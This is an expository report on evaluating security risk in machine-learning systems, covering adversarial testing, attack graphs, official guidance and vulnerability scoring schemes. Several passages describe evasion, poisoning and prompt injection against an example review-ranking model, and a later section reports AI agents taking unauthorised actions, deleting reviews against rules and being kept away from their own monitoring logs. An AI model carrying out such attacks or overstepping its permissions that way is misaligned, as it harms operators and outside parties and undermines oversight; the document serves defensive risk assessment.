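Ian Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors about this and explained why in the paper. He argued that, for security, the number of errors can matter less than whether an attacker can find them easily and repeat them. An attacker who makes small calculated changes can produce errors on demand instead of waiting for the system to make a mistake.

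Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, object that researchers test individual models, although attackers face whole systems. Facebook's defence against spam, for example, has four layers. The first three look for automated activity, fake or stolen accounts, and unusual behaviour, and only the fourth examines content. The deep learning models that researchers usually attack are mainly in the fourth layer. A blocked spammer typically can't tell which layer was responsible, so one model's robust accuracy may be a poor measure of how much spam gets through.

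Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from the four top security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 63% reported evaluations on images, and only 20% reported experiments on real machine learning systems. Researchers also tend to measure an attacker's effort by the number of queries to the model, which can be misleading. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past detectors, the winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed entrant used 608. But the winning team was two people who took 42 days, including some time spent waiting to see how others did, while the third-placed entrant was one person who took 12 days. A criminal paying for labour might well prefer the third-placed entrant's method.

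Apruzzese and colleagues also wrote the study of phishing pages described earlier, in which attackers cropped and blurred images. They concluded that attackers who succeed with simple tricks have little reason to compute gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar case for systems that detect network intrusions, since outsiders can't see such a model's gradients and usually can't query it.

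### What worst-case testing is still good for

Gilmer and colleagues' experiment with the digits was itself a worst-case test. They replaced an unrealistic limit on the attacker with a more realistic one and looked for failures as hard as before. Their criticism is therefore a reason to choose the limits more carefully while still searching for the worst case. It is weaker for prompt injection, where testers already let the attacker write almost any text. Nicholas Carlini, who helped break many of the defences described above, has accepted much of the criticism. In slides for a talk, Carlini (2021) urged researchers to attack real systems and noted that the usual bounds don't matter for malware.

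Testers who look for the worst case also don't have to predict attackers' habits, about which the evidence is weak. Apruzzese and colleagues couldn't rule out that attackers had used gradients to make some of the phishing pages. In their 2023 conference slides, they wrote "We cannot prove it (yet)" about whether real attackers compute gradients. Attackers may also drop a habit once a defence stops it from working.

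An attacker doesn't need gradients to find the errors that testers find with them. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2025) suggests that a real attacker could make random changes and keep whichever worked best. Gradients give testers a faster way to find weaknesses that an attacker might find by trial and error.

The strongest evidence for worst-case testing is its record of catching defences that don't work. A company that had bought one of the 12 defences because of its published success rate would have been badly misled, whatever kind of attackers it faced. Some of those defences may still be worth having. Nasr and colleagues think that detectors, which screen a model's inputs or outputs, can block unsophisticated attackers, who may be most of the attackers a company faces.

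Apruzzese and colleagues accept that researchers should study attackers with perfect knowledge, but they object to companies setting priorities that way, since testing and defences cost money and some attacks are rare. Schwerdtner and colleagues consider worst-case figures unsuitable for general risk assessment because these figures leave out how often attacks happen. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) show in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that this frequency can decide whether a defence is worth having. If an ordinary model is 95% accurate, 1% of its inputs are attacks that always succeed, and all mistakes cost the same, a robust model is the better choice only if its own accuracy is above 94.05%.

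## Risk-based security evaluation, step by step

The 1% in that comparison depends on where the model is deployed. The same spam detector might face attacks all day on a public email service and none on a company's internal message board, so nobody could find the figure by studying the model alone. A risk-based evaluation therefore starts with a system in use or about to be used, and the attackers who could plausibly reach it.

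Bitton, Maman and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems*, argue that the usual tools don't suit this kind of evaluation. Toolkits for attacking models measure how well an attack works against a model, without accounting for where the model runs or who can query it. Tools for assessing computer networks record which machines an intruder could reach, but treat training data like any other file, even though changing it could change the model's decisions.

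Breier, Baldwin and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Management Framework for Machine Learning Security*, give a second reason to look beyond the model. Machine learning researchers nearly always try to lower risk by making models more robust, but risk management also includes other responses, such as planning how the business will keep running when the system fails. Such a plan can limit the damage even from an attack that nobody foresaw.

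The procedure below has ten steps: set the scope, list the assets, choose the threat actors, list the attacks, check which are feasible, test those, judge the impact, choose defences, record the residual risk, and reassess after changes. It combines several published frameworks, which differ in order and emphasis. The example is again the online shop whose model ranks buyers' reviews, and some of its details are invented.

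### Scope and assets

The evaluator first defines the boundaries of the system. Bitton and colleagues show why evaluating the model alone is not enough, using the machine learning platforms of Uber and Google as references. In research, a data scientist typically trains a model on one machine with a fixed dataset and carries out each step by hand. In production, the model works with live data on a cluster of machines, and software retrains it automatically as the data change.

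Suppose the shop's data scientist trained the first version of the model on an old file of reviews, and the shop now retrains it every week on whatever buyers have posted. A false buyer could not have altered the old file but can easily add to the new data, so an evaluator who tested only the first version would miss the possibility of poisoning. The scope should therefore include the account system, the form for posting reviews, the stored reviews, the weekly retraining, and the page that displays the results. It can leave out the warehouse, and the payment system if that shares no passwords or servers with the rest.

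In 2021 Microsoft published a framework for assessing the security of AI systems, from collecting data to deploying the model, along with suppliers, backups and recovery plans. Microsoft warned that relying too heavily on academic adversarial machine learning "oversimplifies the problem in practice". Breier and colleagues suggest questions for each stage of a system's life, such as whether the data came from trustworthy sources, who can copy or change the trained model, and whether anything checks the model's output before people act on it.

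The next step is to list the assets. Bitton and colleagues name 15 kinds in a typical production system, from the store of raw data to the software that monitors performance. Some are easy to forget, such as the labels, which are the answers a model learns to reproduce. If the shop uses shoppers' "helpful" votes as labels, anyone who can vote has some influence over the model, even without writing a review.

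A design team can look for such problems before it builds anything. The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, a think tank, published an analysis for this purpose in 2020. According to Dark Reading's *Architectural Analysis IDs 78 Specific Risks in Machine-Learning Systems*, the analysis divides a typical system into nine components, including raw data, the learning algorithm and the outputs, and identifies 78 security risks among them. One risk is that attackers will gradually push a system that keeps learning in a direction its developers didn't intend. This could happen to the shop's model through weekly retraining.

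The analysis is most useful as a checklist to avoid overlooking risks. Its 78 risks are those of a typical system, so the shop would still have to find out which ones apply to its own. Gary McGraw, who co-founded the institute, said that identifying the risks is "more than half the battle", but this seems too generous, since he also says that the analysis is not so much about what to do.

### Threat actors and attacks

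Breier and colleagues classify attackers by motive, goal, skill and equipment. The attackers range from hobbyists with few resources, through activists and organised criminals, to state-sponsored groups with almost unlimited resources. Bitton and colleagues also distinguish what an attacker can access from what an attacker knows. A person may know which algorithm a company uses without having access to it. Access also varies in degree. Some models return a numerical score with every answer, others return only the answer, and the false buyer sees even less than that, just a position on a page.

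The shop's evaluator might settle on four actors.

| Threat actor | Aim | Access | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| False buyer | Promote or damage one product | Can post reviews and see their order | A general idea of what the model does |
| Business that sells fake reviews | Sell top positions to many merchants | The same, through hundreds of accounts | Records of which past reviews ranked well |
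| Dishonest employee | Money or revenge | Training data, perhaps the model itself | Most of how the system works |
| Outside intruder | Steal or change data | None before breaking in | Little at first |

The evaluator leaves out state-sponsored attackers because they have little to gain from changing the order of kettle reviews, and should record that reason. Breier and colleagues insist that evaluators document their reasons for dropping a security control from the assessment as irrelevant, and omitting a threat actor can distort the result just as badly.

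The evaluator then lists what each actor might do. Bitton and colleagues sort threats into eight categories and describe 21 techniques for carrying them out. Evasion, poisoning and model extraction all belong on the shop's list. So does what they call "wrong prediction flooding", in which an attacker, perhaps a rival shop, causes so many errors that the model becomes useless. The evaluator can probably leave out membership inference, since the training data are public reviews. Ordinary break-ins must stay on the list, because an intruder who can copy the model file doesn't need to extract the model through queries.

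### Checking which attacks are feasible

Every attack depends on certain conditions, and one attack can create the conditions for another. An attack graph is a diagram of these dependencies. Its starting points are facts about the system, such as an open network connection or a known flaw in a program, and its rules connect those facts to what an attacker could gain from them. Bitton and colleagues added facts and rules for machine learning to MulVAL, a free program that builds attack graphs for computer networks.

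A small graph for the shop needs only five rules, written here as the rows of a table.

| The attacker needs all of these | The attacker gains |
|---|---|
| An account; a form that accepts reviews of products the account never bought | The ability to post false reviews |
| The ability to post false reviews; wording that the model already favours | A misleading review at the top of the page |
| The ability to post false reviews; weekly retraining on posted reviews; no screening of the training data | A model that favours the attacker's chosen wording |
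| The ability to post false reviews; a model that favours the attacker's chosen wording | A misleading review at the top of the page |
| An administrator's password; a login page open to the internet | A misleading review at the top of the page |

The attacker needs every item in the left-hand cell of a row. If several rows lead to the same gain, any one of them is enough. The attacker can therefore reach the top of the page in three ways: evasion, poisoning or a stolen password.

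Evasion and poisoning both depend on posting false reviews, so accepting reviews only from confirmed buyers would hinder both. An evaluator who considered the attacks one at a time could easily miss this shared defense. It would not protect against a stolen password. An attacker could also still buy a product in order to review it, but each false review would then cost the price of the product.

Bitton and colleagues demonstrate their program on a simplified company network with deliberate weaknesses. The attacker wants the company's model to give a wrong answer for a chosen input, and the graph contains two routes. On the first, the attacker poses as a customer, queries the model over the internet, and uses its answers to work out an input that fools it. On the second, longer route, the attacker takes control of the company's web server through a flaw in its software, uses that server to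 reach a database inside the network, and exploits a flaw in the database to alter the training data. The company retrains its model every hour, so the poisoned version soon goes into service.

Poisoning, the second route, would do more damage, but they judge the first about twice as risky because poisoning requires the attacker to exploit three weaknesses in a row. The two routes also need different repairs. Updating the web server would block the second, but the company can't close the first because real customers also have to query the model.

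An attack graph's main limitation is that it contains only the attacks somebody has described to the program. Bitton and colleagues acknowledge that MulVAL needs regular maintenance as new techniques appear. Their demonstration doesn't establish that attack graphs make risk assessment "very accurate", as they claim, because it covers two attack techniques on an invented network and doesn't compare the results with real attacks.

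### Testing the feasible attacks

Testers should have the same access as the threat actor they imitate. To imitate the false buyer, they would write reviews from scratch, post them to a private copy of the shop, and see only where each one appears on the page. Within those limits, they should look for the most damaging wording, as in a worst-case test.

If 30 of the testers' 100 reviews reach the top, that roughly supports the 30% chance of harm the shop used in its earlier calculation. Poisoning needs a separate test. The testers add, say, 200 false reviews to a copy of one week's training data, retrain the model, and check whether reviews with the attacker's wording now rank higher.

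Microsoft's free tool Counterfit can automate part of this by running published attacks against a model, including evasion, model extraction and model inversion. It works with text, images and tables, and can simulate an attacker who knows the model's internals or one who can only query it. The 2021 version can also corrupt inputs in ordinary ways, which helps test for accidental failures.

A tool like this gives the shop a quick first result, but people should also try to break the system. In the competition described earlier, people broke defences in cases where an automated search had failed.

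### Judging impact and choosing defences

The impact of an attack depends on the route as well as the goal. A false buyer who evades the model promotes one product until somebody notices the review. If they poison the model instead, every product page could be unreliable until the shop retrains the model on clean data. Breier and colleagues also separate the immediate impact of an attack from its later effects, such as customers leaving. The shop has to pay refunds immediately, but it may take a year to find out how many buyers have stopped trusting its reviews.

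Breier and colleagues offer a method for deciding which defences need attention. They call each control or good practice an "evaluation factor" and sort the factors into four groups, covering the data, the model, the environment it runs in, and general security. Each factor has a rating, fixed across evaluations, for how much it contributes to confidentiality, integrity and availability, both in preventing an attack and in dealing with one afterwards. The evaluator then rates how much the factor matters to each asset and how well the organisation has implemented it. Weighting the ratings lets the evaluator find controls that matter a great deal but are badly implemented.

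At the shop, checking that reviewers are real buyers would mostly protect integrity before an attack. Keeping a clean copy of last month's model would help afterwards, since the shop could restore it within minutes of discovering poisoned data. A shop that rated only preventive controls might not think to keep one.

The ratings are judgements, so Breier and colleagues advise varying each implementation rating to find out which ones change the result. A deeper problem is that the final scores measure how well controls are in place, not how often attacks get past them, so they are better for finding gaps than for proving that a system is secure. A shop could score highly and still fail the test with 100 reviews.

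The method also includes a search for the best value for money. In a small example with three controls, Breier and colleagues conclude that it is most efficient to implement them to 80%, 70% and 70% of the maximum. This result depends heavily on their assumed cost curve, under which any single control gives the most protection per unit of cost at 75%, whatever it protects. A company would need its own cost figures before relying on such a result.

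Choosing defences is also harder for machine learning than for ordinary software, where a developer can often repair a flaw by changing some code. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) reports on a workshop where security, AI and legal specialists discussed this difference. Repairing a model may mean retraining it, which can be expensive, can make it perform worse on ordinary inputs, and may not fix the flaw. It can also be unclear what counts as a flaw. For example, sunglasses may confuse a facial recognition system, but few people would call wearing them an attack.

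Musser and colleagues therefore expect that organisations will often leave a system running with known weaknesses and try to limit the damage. The shop may never stop its model from favouring a certain style of writing, but it can still restrict who posts reviews, or prevent a new review from reaching the top until it has been on the page for a week.

### Residual risk and reassessment

The shop's register already records a residual risk of 5% a year after the new control. A useful record would also include the evidence for that figure, the name of the person who accepted the risk, and the attacks that nobody tested. If the evaluator left the stolen-password case to another team, its entry should read "not tested" instead of "low". Otherwise the next reader may think the risk was tested and found to be low.

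The evaluator also decides what would make the assessment out of date, such as retraining the model. Musser and colleagues point out that weaknesses can be short-lived in models that companies update constantly, and that attacks and defences may not carry over from one version to the next. The shop can't repeat ten steps every week, but it could rerun its main tests after each retraining and save the full procedure for larger changes.

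Some of these changes will appear unrelated to the model. If the shop adds a language model that summarises reviews, the form for posting them stays the same, but an attacker can now use it for prompt injection. Or a different company, with more accounts, might take over selling fake reviews. After either change, the evaluator should revisit the table of threat actors and the attack graph.

### The gap between builders and deployers

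There may also be no single person who knows enough to do all this. Gupta and Galinkin (2020) write in *Green Lighting ML* that when the people who build a model hand it over to others to deploy, the deployers often don't know the details of the model, and so don't know how somebody might attack it. The deployers concentrate on keeping the service running and able to handle more users. They may know a lot about security in general but very little about attacks on machine learning. Gupta and Galinkin add that very few interfaces to models check anything about an input except its dimensions.

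At the shop, the data scientist might know that a few hundred unusual reviews can easily sway the model, and the deployment engineer might know that it retrains on unscreened reviews. Each fact looks harmless to the person who knows it, but together they make poisoning possible, and building the attack graph requires both. Microsoft reached a similar conclusion from its own operations and designed its framework for AI researchers, machine learning engineers, security architects and security analysts to use together.

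Gupta and Galinkin cite a 2020 Microsoft survey in which 22 of 28 companies did nothing to secure their machine learning systems. The survey is too small and too old to show what companies do now, but it suggests a more basic problem than a badly organised handover, since most of those companies had no security work to hand over.

In *The State of AI Ethics*, Gupta recommended a risk-aware methodology without describing one. *Green Lighting ML*, which he wrote with Galinkin, gives part of such a methodology. It calls for developers to build risk assessment into their normal work, with defined responsibilities and a way to score a model's risk, but it leaves the scoring method for future research.

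### What official texts ask for

In December 2025 the US standards agency NIST released a preliminary draft of its *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), or Cyber AI Profile. The profile applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI. The public could comment until 30 January 2026, and NIST planned a fuller public draft for later that year.

According to a summary on Mondaq, a site that carries articles by law firms, the draft recommends that organisations keep inventories of their models, data sets, access keys and AI agents, and map how data move between them. They should check where training data come from as carefully as they would check software. Their risk assessments should cover evasion and data poisoning, and be repeated more often than those for other technology. A named person should be responsible for what an AI system does.

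These recommendations correspond to several of the steps above, especially listing assets, listing attacks and reassessing. The draft sets out desired results rather than a test procedure, and it is not binding. Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* says regulators and plaintiffs may nevertheless use the draft to judge whether a company took reasonable care.

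The European Union's AI Act is binding, but its main security duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 9 requires the provider of such a system to manage risks throughout the system's life. The provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse, then test the system and make sure the residual risk is acceptable. Article 15 requires suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and names poisoning, evasion and attacks on confidentiality.

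Under a 2026 amendment, these duties apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system. The shop's review model would probably not count as high-risk, so the shop could skip the whole procedure without breaching either article.

The most recent American guidance covers companies that develop the most capable AI systems. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for training and evaluating AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks by taking actions such as running programs or sending messages. According to ExecutiveGov, the guidance's title uses "super intelligence" because an executive order tells federal agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence".

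According to The National Law Review, the agencies want developers to carry out a structured risk assessment before starting a training run, evaluation or deployment. One assessment can cover several runs. Work should begin only when the organisation's leaders are satisfied with the risk. After an incident, developers should check that their controls work and document the residual risk they have accepted before they resume.

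This moves risk assessment earlier than in the shop's case. An agent with internet access can do harm while its developer is still training it, whereas the shop can train its model safely and consider attackers when it opens the model to the public.

### When the AI system is the source

In an ordinary cybersecurity incident, somebody attacks a system or the information in it. The October practices add the "control incident", in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break its operator's limits. The AI system is the source of the incident instead of the target. The National Law Review gives unauthorised financial transactions and unauthorised messages to outsiders as examples. One event can be both a cybersecurity incident and a control incident, as when an agent breaks into another company's computers.

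Suppose the shop replaces its review-summarising model with an agent that can also delete reviews and pay refunds. An attacker posts a review containing an instruction to delete every complaint about a certain kettle, and the agent does so. This is prompt injection, with the agent as the target. In a second case, there is no attacker. A manager tells the agent to raise average ratings by helping unhappy customers, but it breaks the shop's rules by deleting their reviews instead. Here the agent is the source. Better protection against prompt injection would have prevented only the first case, even though the same reviews might disappear in both.

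The agencies make the same distinction, counting an action as instructed if it results from an attacker's prompt injection or from a backdoor planted in the model. Investigators therefore have to find out why the agent acted before they can classify an incident, which is why the practices include preserving logs and copies of the model.

The ten steps still work for an agent, with some changes. The evaluator adds the agent itself to the table of threat actors and treats its permissions as its access. The attack graph then needs a new starting point, which is everything the agent could do if it stopped following its instructions. The agent doesn't need to steal a password if the shop has already given it one. The agencies recommend giving agents as few permissions as possible, and designing controls on the assumption that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in their configuration.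 They also advise developers to keep agents away from the logs and monitoring software that record what they do.

TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security vendor Mitiga, criticises the practices for concentrating on the laboratories. It counts roughly 30 cases, disclosed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta between July and October 2026, in which agents took unauthorised actions during training or evaluation. About half affected an outside party, and none of the victims it lists was training or evaluating an agent at the time. The author has a commercial interest in persuading companies that they need protection, but the practices do leave a gap. They recommend that developers notify victims, including those whose systems an agent merely passed through, which helps victims after the event but doesn't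 help the shop prepare for somebody else's agent.

The same article objects that the definition leaves out prompt injection. This omission is less serious, because other guidance may cover prompt injection. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to update its general incident-handling guide. One part would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunctions and unintended actions.

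### Paperwork and automated checks

A company could follow all ten steps and produce little more than paperwork. The shop's assessment already has two tables, a register entry and a list of untested attacks. Staff have to keep these current while the model changes every week, and they may well start copying last month's answers.

Gupta and Galinkin observed that researchers widely cited earlier formats for documents describing models and data sets to their users, but few developers adopted them. They hypothesize that these documents take too much manual work and bring too little benefit, particularly when nobody enforces their use.

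Gupta and Galinkin propose automating the checks. Software developers already use programs that test each new version of their code and show a green light if it passes. They would add security and ethics checks to the same process, so that a deployment engineer could see at a glance whether a model had passed. They cite research that found people have more trust in open-source projects that display badges for passing tests. But a badge for a weak test could do harm by reassuring people about a model that isn't secure.

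*Green Lighting ML* contains no evidence that the proposal works. Gupta and Galinkin had not built a prototype, and planned to test one later with a few organisations. Microsoft reported in 2021 that organisations of all sizes had downloaded Counterfit, which shows demand for automated attack tests. Microsoft published no comparison of how often attacks succeeded with and without the tool. Bitton and colleagues automated the search for routes through a network, but people still had to write the rules.

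Generative AI could do some of the writing. In August 2026, NIST released a draft guide with sample instructions for using AI to compare an organisation's policies with the agency's cybersecurity framework. MeriTalk's *NIST Drafts Guide for Using AI in Cyber Framework Assessments* reports that the guide does not present its examples as methods of assessment, and that it calls for qualified people to review the output. However, a well-written description of the shop's policy on reviews is not evidence that the policy stops false buyers.

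The repetitive parts are still worth automating. After each weekly retraining, the shop could run 500 stored misleading reviews through the new model and block its release if more of them reached the top than the week before. This would take no staff time and would catch some poisoning. It would miss a false buyer who had found new wording, so somebody would have to keep adding reviews to the stored set. People would also have to choose the threat actors, judge the harm, and notice when the shop had started using the model for a new purpose.

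## How attacks are scored and ranked

Before the shop's staff can keep a stored set of test reviews up to date, they have to decide which attacks to work on, because they can't investigate every attack on their list in the same month. Security teams often score each weakness and start with the highest. Several groups have designed such scores for attacks on machine learning. Most of the inputs are people's judgements, and the way a formula combines them can change which attack ranks first.

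### What CVSS measures

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), owned by the US non-profit FIRST, is the usual way to score vulnerabilities in ordinary software. Version 4.0 came out on 1 November 2023, according to the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD).

An assessor starts with the base metrics, which describe the weakness itself. Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* lists several, including the privileges an attacker needs, whether a user has to do something for the attack to work, and the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. The assessor rates the damage twice, once for the vulnerable system and once for other systems that the attack affects through it.

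The assessor can then add threat metrics, which reflect what is known about attackers, and environmental metrics, which reflect the organisation's own circumstances. Under FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* specification, a score calculated without these metrics uses the most severe values for both. Scores range from 0 to 10.

FIRST warns in its *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) that a base score measures severity, not risk, and that nobody should assess risk from it alone. A flaw in a program has the same base score at every company, even one that runs the program on a computer with no network connection.

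CVSS is also an awkward fit for attacks on models. Suppose 30% of the false buyer's reviews reach the top of the page. The closest base metric, attack complexity, can only be low or high, so an assessor can't record the 30% or note that the rate might be 10% next week, after the shop retrains its model.

### Severity from experts' comparisons

Bitton and colleagues, who built the attack graphs described earlier, modeled their attack score on the structure of CVSS. The score covers the access and knowledge an attack requires, how complex it is to carry out, how much damage it does, and how well it performs. As in CVSS, some attributes belong to the technique itself, while others depend on where the model runs.

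The next step was to decide how much each attribute should count. People are much better at comparing two items than at ranking a long list, but the number of pairs grows quickly, and twenty attributes make 190 pairs. The analytic hierarchy process, a method for group decisions, reduces the work by arranging the attributes in a tree, so that experts compare attributes only within the same group and then compare the groups. With four groups of five attributes, an expert would make 10 comparisons within each group and 6 between the groups, or 46 in all.

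In one question, the experts judged whether it is harder for an attacker to get data resembling the training data or to control what a sensor picks up, and by how much. They answered on a nine-level scale.

In an invented example of how such answers become weights, an expert compares three things an attacker might need: the model file, access to the training data, and a collection of similar data. The expert judges the model file twice as hard to get as the training data and six times as hard to get as similar data. The expert also judges the training data three times as hard to get as similar data.

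| | Model file | Training data | Similar data | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model file | 1 | 2 | 6 | 0.6 |
| Training data | 1/2 | 1 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Similar data | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.1 |

These answers fit together perfectly, because 2 × 3 = 6. Dividing the entries in any column by the column's total therefore gives the same three weights. Real answers seldom fit so well, and the method includes a check called the consistency ratio:

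consistency ratio = (λ − n) / ((n − 1) × R).

Here n is the number of items, and λ is the largest eigenvalue of the table of answers, which equals n when the answers are perfectly consistent. R is the average of (λ − n)/(n − 1) for tables filled in at random, about 0.58 for three items. If the expert had said 4 instead of 6, the ratio would be about 0.02. If the expert had called the model file and similar data equally hard to get, it would be about 0.32. Bitton and colleagues asked experts to revise their answers until the ratio was below 0.1.

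In this part of the score, harder requirements have higher weights and lower an attack's severity, because fewer attackers can meet them. A simplified version of the score is 1 minus the weight of the one thing an attack needs. An evasion attack that needs only similar data gets 0.9, a poisoning attack that needs the training data gets 0.7, and an attack that needs the model file gets 0.4. The real score is a weighted average over many more attributes, and it rises with greater damage and higher success rates.

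Eight specialists in security and adversarial machine learning filled in the questionnaire. Their agreement was 0.75 on Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1, and Bitton and colleagues count anything above 0.6 as strong. The experts considered the deployed model file the hardest for an attacker to get, and they thought knowledge was easier to obtain than access. They rated tampering and information disclosure as worse than denial of service. They gave more weight to what an attacker needs than to either the damage or the success rate.

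The highest scores went to evasion attacks that need only the model's decisions, evasion attacks developed on a substitute model, and model extraction by querying. Poisoning scored relatively low despite the damage it can do, because the attacker must be able to write to the training data.

That last result would mislead the shop, where anyone who posts a review is adding to next week's training data. The environmental attributes and the attack graph are meant to correct for such differences, but an evaluator who used only the published ranking would rank poisoning too low. The eight experts' agreement doesn't solve this, because they were all asked about systems in general. It also can't show that they were right about attackers, and Bitton and colleagues did not check the ranking against real incidents.

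### OWASP's score for AI agents

OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common security weaknesses in software, is developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). An earlier description, OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Scoring System*, called CVSS insufficient for AI and listed adversarial attacks as the first reason. That version focused on large language models and cloud services. Version 0.8, released on 19 March 2026, covers AI agents (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*).

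An assessor using version 0.8 begins with a CVSS score and adds an "uplift" for what the agent is able to do. The uplift depends on ten factors, including whether the agent acts without human approval, how powerful its tools are, whether it keeps memories between sessions, and how hard its decisions are to trace. Each factor scores 0, 0.5 or 1. The formulas are

uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (sum of the ten factors / 10) × threat multiplier,

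AIVSS score = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor.

The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are already exploiting the weakness, 0.97 if somebody has published a working example, and 0.50 if the weakness is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1.00 with weak defences or none, 0.83 with partial ones, and 0.67 with strong ones.

In one of OWASP's ten worked examples, an attacker gradually changes the goal of an online assistant over several conversations until it gives inaccurate answers. The attack's CVSS score is just 2.1. The factors add up to 6.5, so the uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98, and the final score is 7.1, which counts as high. OWASP concludes that when most of a score comes from the uplift, the organisation should restrict the agent instead of focusing on the technical flaw. If this assistant had no long-term memory and could not modify itself, its factors would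 add up to 4.5 and its score would be 5.5.

This is useful advice that CVSS alone would not have produced. But AIVSS separates the same ten examples less well. Their CVSS scores range from 2.1 to 9.4, while their AIVSS scores range only from 7.1 to 10.0, and seven of them are rated critical. OWASP tells assessors to treat scores within one severity band as equivalent, so a team with these ten problems would have seven sharing the top priority. The examples all assume weak defences, which makes the clustering worse.

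A single judgement can also move a score across a boundary. OWASP gives the assistant a full point for self-modification because the assistant updates its own goals. Under the rubric, an agent should get a full point only if it can alter its tools or the flow of its program, or write and run code, and half a point if it can change only its instructions or settings. Another assessor could reasonably give the assistant half a point, which would make the score 6.7, or medium.

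OWASP advises against averaging AIVSS scores because they are ordinal. They rank problems, but the gap between 5 and 6 need not equal the gap between 9 and 10. Yet the formula itself adds up ten ratings, treating half a point of memory as equal to half a point of autonomy. Bitton and colleagues instead asked experts how much each attribute should count. OWASP also calls the 0.67 factor for strong defences provisional and says it will adjust it as organisations report their experience. With that factor, even the worst possible weakness scores 6.7, which is rated medium.

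AIVSS does little to fill the gaps in CVSS for the shop's review model. The assessor must still start from a CVSS score, and the formula does not include the share of misleading reviews that reach the top. The threat multiplier is the only term that reflects how attackers behave, and its default is 0.97. The score would be more useful if the shop introduced an agent that could delete reviews and pay refunds, because the factors would draw attention to those permissions. OWASP is also working on decision trees that would lead from a problem to a recommended response, which may suit such a shop better than a numeric score.

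### FRAME's questionnaire and feasibility score

FRAME, by Shapira and colleagues, comes closer to scoring a risk. It is meant for people who know their system well but know little about adversarial machine learning. The system's owner picks one threat actor and answers 33 questions: 11 about the damage different attacks would do, 18 about security, and 4 about the kind of model and data. ChatGPT rewords the questions to suit the system. For the review model, it changed a general question about manipulating inputs into one about how easily the attacker can submit new reviews.

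Most answers are in words, such as "very easy" or "medium", which the program converts to numbers from 0 to 1. It then works through a prepared list of attacks that shows which conditions each attack requires and which kinds of damage it would cause.

The first calculation is feasibility, the extent to which this attacker could carry out this attack on this system. The program multiplies the scores of all the conditions that matter:

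F = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ.

Suppose an evasion attack on the shop depends on how easily the false buyer can post reviews (0.9), how much the buyer learns from a review's position (0.7), and how weakly the shop screens new reviews (0.8). The attack's feasibility is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.504. The program scores digital attacks, such as posting text, separately from physical ones, such as putting a sticker on a road sign.

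Multiplying the scores makes sense when an attacker needs every condition to hold, since one impossible condition rules out the attack. But the result also depends on how finely an expert divides the conditions. If the expert splits one condition that scores 0.8 into two that each score 0.8, the attack's feasibility score falls by a fifth, although the attacker's job is no harder.

A buyer who sees only positions on a page can't use an attack that requires the model's numerical scores, so the program sets the final score of any such attack to zero.

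### Rescaling feasibility

Products of many fractions can be extremely small, so the program takes logarithms and stretches the results to fill the range from 0 to 1:

N = (log(F + ε) − min) / (max − min).

The minimum and maximum are the lowest and highest values of log(F + ε) among all the attacks on that system, calculated separately for digital and physical attacks. The small number ε is there because zero has no logarithm.

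If ε is ignored, three digital attacks with feasibilities of 0.5, 0.05 and 0.005 have rescaled values of 1, 0.5 and 0, because each attack is a tenth as feasible as the one before. On a better protected system, the same attacks might each be only a tenth as feasible, at 0.05, 0.005 and 0.0005, but their rescaled values would still be 1, 0.5 and 0.

A FRAME score of 6 on one system may therefore mean something different from a 6 on another. This matters for products that contain several models, because Shapira and colleagues propose scoring each model separately and merging the results into one list ordered by severity. In that list, an easy attack on a badly protected model could rank the same as the least difficult attack on a well protected one.

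ε can matter as well. If one attack on the list is impossible, its feasibility is zero and ε alone determines the bottom of the scale. Suppose the easiest attack has a feasibility of 0.5. An attack with a feasibility of 0.05 would then get about 0.82 if ε is one in a million, but about 0.63 if ε is one in a thousand.

### Success rates from published papers

A feasible attack can still fail, so the program also needs a success rate. To find it, Shapira and colleagues searched for papers published since 2010 in leading conferences and journals, and used the language model ChatGPT-4o to extract each attack, its target and how often it worked. One paper can yield several records, for instance one for images and another for text.

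If the collection contains attacks that match the system exactly, the program uses only those. Otherwise it relaxes the match in steps and gives less weight to less similar records:

success rate = (w₁B₁ + w₂B₂ + … + wₙBₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ),

where B is the average success rate at each step and w is that step's weight. Suppose a fairly close group of attacks succeeded 80% of the time and has a weight of 3, while a looser group succeeded 40% of the time and has a weight of 1. The estimate is (3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.4) / 4 = 0.7.

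Using an estimate saves the shop from running every attack itself. The quality of the estimate depends on how much relevant research there is, and coverage is uneven. Computer vision accounts for 56% of the publications and cybersecurity for 21%. Between 2017 and 2021, there were about ten times as many papers on vision as on language. More than 80% of the records are attacks on integrity, and only 4% are attacks on availability. A program looking for attacks that slow down a review-reading model may therefore have to rely on records of loosely related attacks.

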